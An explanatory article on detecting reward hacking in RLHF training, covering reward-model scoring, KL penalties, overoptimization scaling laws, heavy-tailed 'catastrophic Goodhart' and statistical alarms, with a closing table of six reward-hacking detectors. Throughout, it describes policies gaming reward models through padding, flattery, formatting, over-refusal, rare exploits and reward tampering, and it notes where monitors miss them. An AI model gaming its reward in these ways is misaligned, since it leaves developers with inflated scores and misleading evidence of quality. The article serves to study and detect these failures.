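# Detecting abnormal gains in reward model scores during training

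## How can a reward model's score rise while the answers get worse?

Chatbot developers commonly train a language model to raise the score that a second model, the reward model, gives its answers. The reward model stands in for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and it learns to predict which one they pick. If the score rises during training, the answers may have improved, or the language model may have picked up a habit that the reward model overrates, in which case the answers stay the same or get worse. Detecting abnormal gains means telling these two cases apart during training.

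The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in training a current model. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness, and uses a trained reward model as the day-to-day measure of them.

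### The three stages of training

Training starts from a model that can only continue text. Lambert illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model at this stage, and the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with unneeded text about Florida's governor, an executive order and a deadline under a gambling law. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train such a model on example prompts with good answers until it replies in the same way. All later training starts from the resulting model.

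Next comes the reward model. The starting model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Developers then take a copy of the starting model, fit it with a new output layer that returns one number for a whole answer, and train it on the labellers' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

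P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people choose each answer half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over the pairs.

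The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and it begins as another copy of the starting model. At each step the policy answers some prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

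maximise E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, E is the average over both, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers, measured in nats. An answer that the policy gives e (about 2.7) times as often as the starting model did counts as 1 nat in this average. At β = 0.1, a shift of one nat lowers the formula's value unless it raises the average score by at least 0.1 points. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which leaves less room to raise the score.

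According to Lambert, training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### Why a 3 on one prompt need not equal a 3 on another

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, and this has an awkward consequence. Take any reward model r, pick any number c(x) for each prompt x, and define a second reward model:

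r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Then r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). Because c(x) cancels, both reward models predict the same choices on every pair, have the same training loss and rank the answers to any one prompt identically. No amount of preference data can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues advise against directly comparing answers to different prompts, since a suitable choice of c reverses their order.

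Suppose two answers to a request to fix a bug score 3 and 1, and two answers to a request for a limerick score 5 and 3. Both pairs differ by 2, so the formula predicts an 88% preference for the higher-scoring answer in each, but a score of 3 belongs to the better bug fix and the worse limerick. Lowering both limerick scores by 4 would fit the labellers' choices equally well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Developers often shift all scores by the same amount so that they average zero over a dataset, but the scores for one request can still move up or down relative to those for another.

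In practice, a trained reward model does end up with a particular offset for each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the size of these offsets for six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a public collection of answers with human ratings. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. Three of the six models were trained on ratings instead of pairs, which does penalise a wrong offset, but they still fell in this range.

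Raw scores do carry some information across prompts, though it is mixed with an offset of unknown size. On the older HelpSteer collection, where people did rate the answers to some prompts higher than the answers to others, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores. These answers had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random pick. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score first made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

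Their result on thresholds is probably the more important one for anyone building an alarm. A cut-off that kept 30% of the answers on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. No training took place in between; only the source of the prompts and answers changed. A rule such as "warn when the score passes 8" would have the same problem.

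The term c(x) distorts training less than it distorts a chart of the scores. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score, so c(x) cancels. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm, instead subtracts a separately trained estimate of the expected score. Wu and colleagues prove that under PPO, two reward models that differ only in c(x) can lead to different updates.

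### Exploitation and overoptimization

The proxy score is the score that the reward model gives and that training maximises. The gold score is the quality that the proxy stands in for, as measured by people, a stronger evaluator, or the designer's true objective if it has been written down. In experiments, the gold score often comes from a second, much larger reward model used in place of human labellers, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes.

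Exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy score through a flaw in the scorer while the gold score stalls or falls. Overoptimization is the stage of a training run when the proxy score is still rising but the gold score has begun to fall. Typically both scores rise at first, so a run that ends badly can look healthy for a long time.

A reward model inevitably has flaws because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, which in the standard recipe are between answers from the starting model. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy then changes while the reward model stays fixed. The reward model therefore has to score answers that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Its errors on these answers matter because the optimiser selects for high scores, which favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

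Answer length is the best-documented example. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human raters often struggle to judge complex answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness, and that the reward model learns this association. The policy can then raise its score by repeating itself, adding elaborate formatting and padding with empty phrases. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that, in the three settings they studied, gains in score came largely from longer answers. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers grew during PPO training until they approached the maximum length the model could generate.

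Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. The policy pads a 200-word answer to 500 words, which lowers its real quality by half a point. The reward model's score still rises by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point, which predicts that 73% of people, or sigmoid(1), will prefer the padded answer. In fact 38% do, or sigmoid(−0.5). If the padded answer contributes 4 nats to the KL divergence and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, so padding still gives the policy a net gain of 0.6. Raising β to 0.3 would increase the penalty to 1.2 and remove the incentive to pad, but it would also remove the incentive to make a real 1-point improvement that contributed 4 nats.

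Length is also a good example of how hard it can be to tell whether answers have improved. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings over the starting model on their downstream evaluations. The longer answers may really have been better, or the evaluations may have had the same weakness as the reward model. The result alone does not settle which, and that is a concern for anyone whose gold score comes from another model.

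The same happens with other habits that reward models score too highly. Huang and colleagues list markdown formatting, certain stock phrases and emojis. Wang and colleagues add agreement with the user's beliefs, whether true or false. Lambert also counts excessive refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, as over-optimization.

### What an alarm has to go on

Reinforcement learning needs the proxy score at every step, so it is always available. The gold score is expensive, and developers build a reward model to avoid asking people about every answer. Even in academic-sized experiments, Huang and colleagues sampled 51,200 answers for a dialogue task and about a million for a summarisation task. In practice, a developer has a complete record of the proxy score but only a handful of gold measurements, perhaps none before the run ends, so an alarm has to estimate the gold score from the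 proxy score.

The difficulty is easy to write down. Put both scores on the same scale and call the difference between them the scorer's error. Then, from one step to a later one:

change in average proxy score = change in average gold score + change in average error

Only the left-hand side, the change in score, is known. A rise of 0.5 may mean that the answers improved by 0.5 points and the error stayed the same, or that the answers got worse by 0.3 and the error grew by 0.8. To separate the two terms, a detector needs either a second measurement or an assumption about what a healthy rise looks like. Both depend on some picture of the policy's normal behaviour, which keeps changing because training is meant to change it.

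The most fine-grained alarms flag single answers, which a developer can then discard or pass to a human rater. The free constant causes the most trouble for these alarms, because an unusually high score may only mean that the prompt has a high offset. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Miao and colleagues that avoids raw scores and instead looks for answers whose internal representation is an extreme outlier.

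An alarm on a batch, the set of answers from one training step, uses statistics of the whole set, such as the average. It can detect a slow shift that isn't visible in any single answer. If every answer gets 5% longer, none of them looks odd, but the average over several hundred has clearly moved. A batch alarm misses rare exploits, because a few overrated answers barely change the average. In a batch of 500, five answers that the reward model overrates by 4 points each raise the average score by only 0.04, and a change in the mix of prompts can easily move it by more than that.

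The third possibility is to flag a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from one point in training. If a developer gives two checkpoints the same fixed prompts, c(x) contributes equally to both average scores and cancels when they are compared. The term "overoptimization" applies only at this level because it describes how two averages move over a run, though a single answer can still exploit the scorer. Shihab and colleagues' stress tests, which Wang and colleagues also cover, flag checkpoints where the score gains come from features such as formatting. A flagged checkpoint may still give mostly sound answers, and the flag alone does not identify the bad ones. A detector that works at one level may also fail at another; for example, one that ranks individual answers well can still be a poor guide to when to stop training.

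## What does a normal rise in score look like?

To call a rise in the proxy score abnormal, a developer needs to know how the score moves in a run where the answers keep improving. Most of what researchers know about this goes back to an OpenAI experiment described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers recorded proxy and gold scores as a policy moved away from its starting model. They found simple formulas that fit the gold score well, but were less successful at fitting the proxy score.

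### An experiment with a known gold score

Gao and colleagues took their gold scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They sampled pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

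They then raised the proxy score in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the policy. A larger n means stronger selection. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

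Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model. The fitted formulas are:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails at the very start of a run.

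Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score never fell as the number of answers grew, but the gold score fell and then recovered. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

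### The peak leaves no mark on the proxy score

The slope of the formula for reinforcement learning is a − b − b·log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or a KL of about 7.4 nats. The gain falls back to zero when log d = a/b = 2, at a KL of about 55 nats, where the policy is no better than the starting model.

The proxy score needs a separate assumption. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it, but they report that it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. Suppose it grows as 1.2d:

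| KL (nats) | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.00 |

The proxy column doesn't show where the gold score peaks. The gold score is also nearly flat around its peak. Between 4 and 16 nats, the gold gain stays within 0.13 of its maximum while the proxy gain doubles. Even a developer who measures the gold score directly, with some noise, will therefore be late to notice that it has started to fall.

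The location of the peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to about 20. A curve fitted to one run may therefore be a poor baseline for another.

It's tempting to watch the gap between the two scores instead. But the gap widens in healthy runs too. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for good answers and partly for lucky noise, and the expected share of real improvement is:

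Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

If noise and real quality have equal variances, a rise of 2 points in the proxy score contains 1 point of real improvement, and a rise of 20 contains 10. The gap between the proxy score and real quality keeps growing, but the answers still improve. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise of this kind cannot make the gold score fall, so the fall in their runs must have had another cause. They attribute it mainly to the reward model's errors in scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

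### What later work confirmed and changed

The experiment left the role of preference data unclear, since a and b did not follow a clean rule as the number of comparisons changed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as:

√( min( log M, K ) )

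More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, after which the amount of data limits further gains. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and M runs from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, and so roughly doubles the KL that optimisation can reach before it stops helping.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80%. The first two are so close that the square root in √(log M) is hard to confirm from these runs, although its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so the law still needs to be tested in real reinforcement learning.

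The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew. With a loose limit on KL, the best results often came after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

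Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as Gao's formula did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for the formula's logarithmic term.

In DPO, the score can also fall while the policy improves. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit score for each answer, β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). For the preferred answers in the dataset, this score fell on average during training, even early on, when win rates were improving. A developer who took falling scores as a bad sign would have stopped runs that were going well. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between the training loss and the win rate, so the loss was no better as a guide.

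Retraining the reward model also changes the expected curve. Suppose a developer splits a run of total length d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate an extra gain of b·d·log k. In the worked example, two rounds would raise the gold gain at d = e from 1.36 to 2.30. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in AlpacaFarm, a controlled benchmark, and found that overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round. With some ways of initialising the policy, however, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

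All of this evidence comes from experiments with models as judges, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves miss cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want. They also warn that the laws may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate the scorer. A smooth formula also doesn't allow for phase transitions, the abrupt changes in behaviour that researchers have seen in some other reinforcement learning environments.

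### Why KL is a better axis than training steps

How far one training step moves a policy depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the KL penalty, so two runs at step 1,000 may be at very different stages. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that stronger penalties made the KL level off earlier. But the gold scores from all these runs lay on the same curve when plotted against KL, so the penalty worked like early stopping in their setting. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, although they suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

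The two policy sizes point the same way. The larger policy moved less per step and still peaked at almost the same KL.

A KL axis also makes the shape of a score chart easier to interpret. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly with steps. Since the proxy score eventually grows linearly with d, a chart of score against steps should be close to a straight line both before and after the gold score peaks. If the line flattens, the penalty may simply have started to limit KL growth.

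The KL divergence from the starting model limits how much a score can normally rise. If the starting model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of that model can raise the average score by more than σ·√(2K). With σ = 1, a policy at 4 nats can gain at most 2.8 points. Aouad and colleagues prove this bound for the gold score, but the same inequality holds for any score with that distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to estimate the best achievable score at every KL using only samples from the starting model, so a developer could in principle draw the curve before training.

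A rise above the ceiling would show that the top scores are more extreme than a normal distribution allows. Staying below the ceiling proves very little, because the padded answers in the earlier example gained 1 point for 4 nats, far below it, while their real quality fell.

### Why KL alone cannot serve as an alarm

The same KL can mean different things. A policy that changes its wording in ways that affect neither score accumulates KL without any exploitation. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a threshold of, say, 10 nats would mean different things for different methods.

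Small values are no safer, because a rare exploit is cheap. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer with probability q, and training raises this to α. When α is small but much larger than q, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the resulting KL divergence as:

KL ≈ α·log(α/q)

If q is one in a million and α is one in a hundred, the approximation gives 0.01 × log(10,000) = 0.09 nats, and the exact figure is 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 100 points, the average score rises by 1 point. Padding needed 4 nats for the same rise, about fifty times as much. At β = 0.1, the penalty on the rare exploit is 0.008 points, far too small to offset the 1-point gain.

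On a chart of KL alone, this run appears to have barely started. Comparing the score with the KL reveals the problem, because with σ = 1 the ceiling on the rise at 0.08 nats is only 0.4 points, and the average score rose by 1 point. But if the reward model overrated the answer by 20 points instead of 100, the average would rise by 0.2 points and stay under the ceiling.

### What happens when the scorer's errors have heavy tails

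Whether a reward model could ever be wrong by 100 points depends on the tail of its error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

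The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to 1/t. These answers score at least t, so if the average started at zero and t is large, they add at least 1/t × t = 1 point to it. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare these answers were originally.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of answers scores above t, which is a heavy tail. A policy can raise its mean score by about 1 point by increasing that fraction to 1/t. This requires a KL divergence of about (1/t)·log(t²), which is 0.09 nats at t = 100 and 0.002 nats at t = 10,000, so more extreme exploits require less divergence. If the fraction is instead e^(−t), which is not a heavy tail, the same gain requires about (1/t)·(t − log t), or 0.95 nats at t = 100 and almost exactly 1 nat at t = 10,000, so more extreme exploits don't require less divergence. In the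 heavy-tailed case, a policy can gain 50 points by increasing the fraction to 50/t, and the KL divergence this requires approaches zero as t grows.

If the gold score, which measures the real quality of the answers, has a light tail, a policy very close to the starting model must have almost the same average gold score. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the gold score barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

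The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, it is more likely that the score and the KL both keep growing. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. They argue that once the score is large, a capped policy gains more by giving up quality for more severe exploits than by exploiting less often.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of excessive optimisation depends on the tail of the difference between goal and measure, which determines whether it is merely useless for the true goal or harms it.

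Light tails remove this danger, but they do not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold score keeps growing as the penalty weakens if error and quality are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the two are independent. Independence is a strong assumption, and one of their examples shows what can happen without it. Quality is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is right about every answer except those with quality between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from answers in that middle range with large positive errors, so selecting strictly for score yields answers whose quality is at most 1. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's gold scores fell,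 although they cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is more sensitive to rare exploits than KL. KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while this divergence averages the ratios and then takes the logarithm, so a few huge ratios dominate it. For the answer that went from one in a million to one in a hundred, it comes to 4.6 nats instead of 0.08. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in score for a family of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail. In its experiments, using Rényi divergence instead of KL also kept proxy and gold scores in better agreement. A weakness for monitoring is that the estimate depends on answers that may not appear in the batch.

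### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens were also roughly normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but real policies don't write random strings.

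A newer reward model gave similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2's scores for a small Llama model's answers to questions from a mathematics contest. In all nine additional cases, the top 20% of scores followed a normal curve, even though the rest of the distribution was lopsided and had several peaks.

These results are reassuring about ordinary answers but provide much less evidence about the far tail, where the theorem applies. A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of containing an answer with a probability of one in a million, and an answer that rare was enough in the example above. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model to the tail or check the stability of its parameters. A light tail in the scores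 suggests a light tail in the errors but doesn't prove it.

Because sampling reaches the far tail so rarely, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings directly, using a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored 2.24 on Starling, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But it was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from that model. The gain would be around 0.02 points, too little to justify such a large divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues leave open whether a stronger search would find something worse.

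## What can be detected from the scores alone?

A rare, heavily overrated answer barely changes the KL divergence, but its score may be far higher than the rest, and a developer can check for such outliers with almost no computation. Several of the tools for monitoring scores come from factory quality control, where engineers have used control charts since the 1920s. These tools detect different kinds of change, and all of them require a record of normal scores.

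### Single spikes

The simplest tool is the z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

The z-score of the newest value x, such as the average score of the latest batch, is z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the values in the record. A common rule raises an alarm when z exceeds 3. If the values follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, this rule raises a false alarm about once in 740 steps.

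A spike can go undetected if it is among the values used to calculate m and s. Suppose ten batches have average scores of 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0. The last is clearly an outlier, but it raises m to 2.4 and s to 1.27, so its z-score is only 2.8. The largest possible z-score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, so no value among ten can reach 3.

The robust version replaces the average with the median. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

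robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last batch has a robust z of 27.

The same problem affects alarms on single answers. A monitor can remove each prompt's free constant by comparing an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. With eight answers per prompt, the ordinary z-score cannot exceed 2.5, however high the top score is. The robust z-score has no such limit, but it fails once more than half the values are abnormal. It also fails for pass/fail rewards if most answers get the same mark, because the MAD is then zero.

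### A few answers that have found an exploit

An exploit usually starts in a small share of answers. The five overrated answers in the earlier batch of 500 raised its average by only 0.04. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 500 scores varies by about 0.045 from batch to batch by chance, so nobody would notice the increase.

The shape of the distribution changes much more. Its usual measures are:

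variance = average of (x − m)²

skewness = average of ((x − m)/s)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((x − m)/s)⁴ − 3

Skewness is positive if the distribution has a longer tail on the right. Excess kurtosis is positive if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. If a share p of the answers gets a bonus of B points and the scores otherwise have a variance of 1, the variance becomes 1 + p(1 − p)B². For normally distributed scores and a bonus of 4 points, the measures change as the exploit spreads:

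| Share using the exploit | Rise in average | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.44 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | −1.28 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 1%, in batches of 500, the average moves by 0.9 times its normal chance variation, the variance by 2.5 times its own, skewness by 4.5 times and kurtosis by 8 times. Kurtosis is the most sensitive of the four because it uses the highest power, which gives extreme scores more weight. This also makes it the easiest to distort. A single answer 8 standard deviations above the average would raise the batch's kurtosis by nearly 6.

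In the last row of the table, every answer uses the exploit. The score distribution has its original shape again and only its average is higher, just as it would be if all the answers had improved. A check on the distribution's shape can therefore detect the exploit only while it is spreading.

It also responds to good discoveries. If a policy learns to write out its working on arithmetic problems and a tenth of its answers gain 4 points as a result, the scores look the same as in the 10% row. High variance isn't a bad sign in itself, either. The popular training algorithm GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide for practitioners, points out that GRPO depends on meaningful variance within each group of answers. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

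Another sign of a spreading exploit is a second peak in the distribution. Hartigan's dip test looks for one by measuring how far the scores are from the closest distribution with a single peak:

D = min over G of ( max over x of | F(x) − G(x) | )

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and G ranges over all single-peaked distributions. In the example, the test becomes useful rather late. When 1% of the answers are overrated, they form only a shoulder on the right side of the curve, so no sample, however large, would reveal a second peak. At 10% there is a second peak, but the dip beside it is too shallow to detect reliably in a few hundred scores. At 50% the two peaks are obvious. Two equally large groups of normally distributed scores with the same spread produce two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

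A mixture of easy and hard prompts can also produce several peaks. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scores described earlier had several, with no policy training involved.

For the early stage, a better choice may be the gap between the top of the distribution and its average:

gap = (99th percentile) − (average)

For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the 99th percentile and the average is 2.33. It rises to 2.9 when 1% of answers use the exploit and to 3.9 when 2% do, although at 2% the average has risen by only 0.08. A single outlier has little effect, because the 99th percentile of 500 scores is roughly the fifth highest. The choice of percentile matters, because the gap between the 95th percentile and the average hardly changes when 1% of answers use the exploit.

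### Small shifts that persist

Some shifts are too small to notice in any one batch but continue for many steps. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

S_t = max( 0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k )

The cumulative sum S starts at zero. At each step, the monitor adds the latest z-score and subtracts an allowance k, resetting S to zero if it becomes negative. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, z-scores of 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9 give sums of 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0, so S grows over the four batches even though none of them looks unusual on its own.

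With the common choice of h = 5, CUSUM detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 steps on average, while the rule z > 3 takes about 44. CUSUM is faster without raising more false alarms. It produces about one every 940 steps if the z-scores are independent and nothing has changed. False alarms may be more frequent in real training, where the z-scores may not be independent because successive batches come from nearly the same policy.

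CUSUM detects small, persistent rises, so it will flag the normal rise in the average score during training unless the z-scores measure departures from an expected curve. A developer can instead apply it to the variance or the top-percentile gap. Healthy training may change these too, but it isn't meant to raise them continually.

### Several statistics at once

Watching ten statistics with ten thresholds soon becomes unwieldy. An isolation forest combines them. It treats each batch as a point whose coordinates are its average, variance, skewness and so on. A tree picks one of these features at random, cuts the data at a random value and repeats this until every point is alone. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. The forest averages over many trees and converts the result into an anomaly score:

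anomaly score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the point (unrelated to the CUSUM threshold h), and c is the number expected for a typical point in a dataset of that size. For 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point that needs 10.2 cuts on average has a score of 0.5, and one that needs 4 has a score of 0.76.

The method needs no examples of exploitation, but it does need a cut-off, which developers often set by assuming that a certain share of the data is abnormal. If they assume 10%, the forest flags a tenth of its training data even if none of it is abnormal.

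### A study of six detectors

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested several of these tools together. They trained agents with five algorithms, including PPO, in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid mazes and three environments built to provoke exploitation. This produced 15,247 episodes, each a single play-through of a task. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), and found exploitation in 21.3% of those.

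The study used six detectors, each for a different category of exploitation. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged episodes that contain exploitation) and recall (the share of exploitative episodes that the detector flags).

| Detector | Condition for a flag | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy to true reward differs from its normal value by a KL divergence above 0.3 | 0.85 |
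| Wireheading (an agent altering its own reward signal) | Reward signal fails an integrity check, or the agent gains unauthorised access to the reward code | 0.83 |
| Proxy optimization | Correlation of proxy and true reward over 50 timesteps is more than 0.5 below the expected value | 0.81 |
| Objective misalignment | Sequence of actions is improbable under a model of normal behaviour, by more than 2 standard deviations | 0.79 |
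| Exploitation patterns | Score is more than 3 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one | 0.77 |
| Reward tampering | Isolation forest on ten features of the rewards puts the episode above the 90th percentile of anomaly scores | 0.73 |

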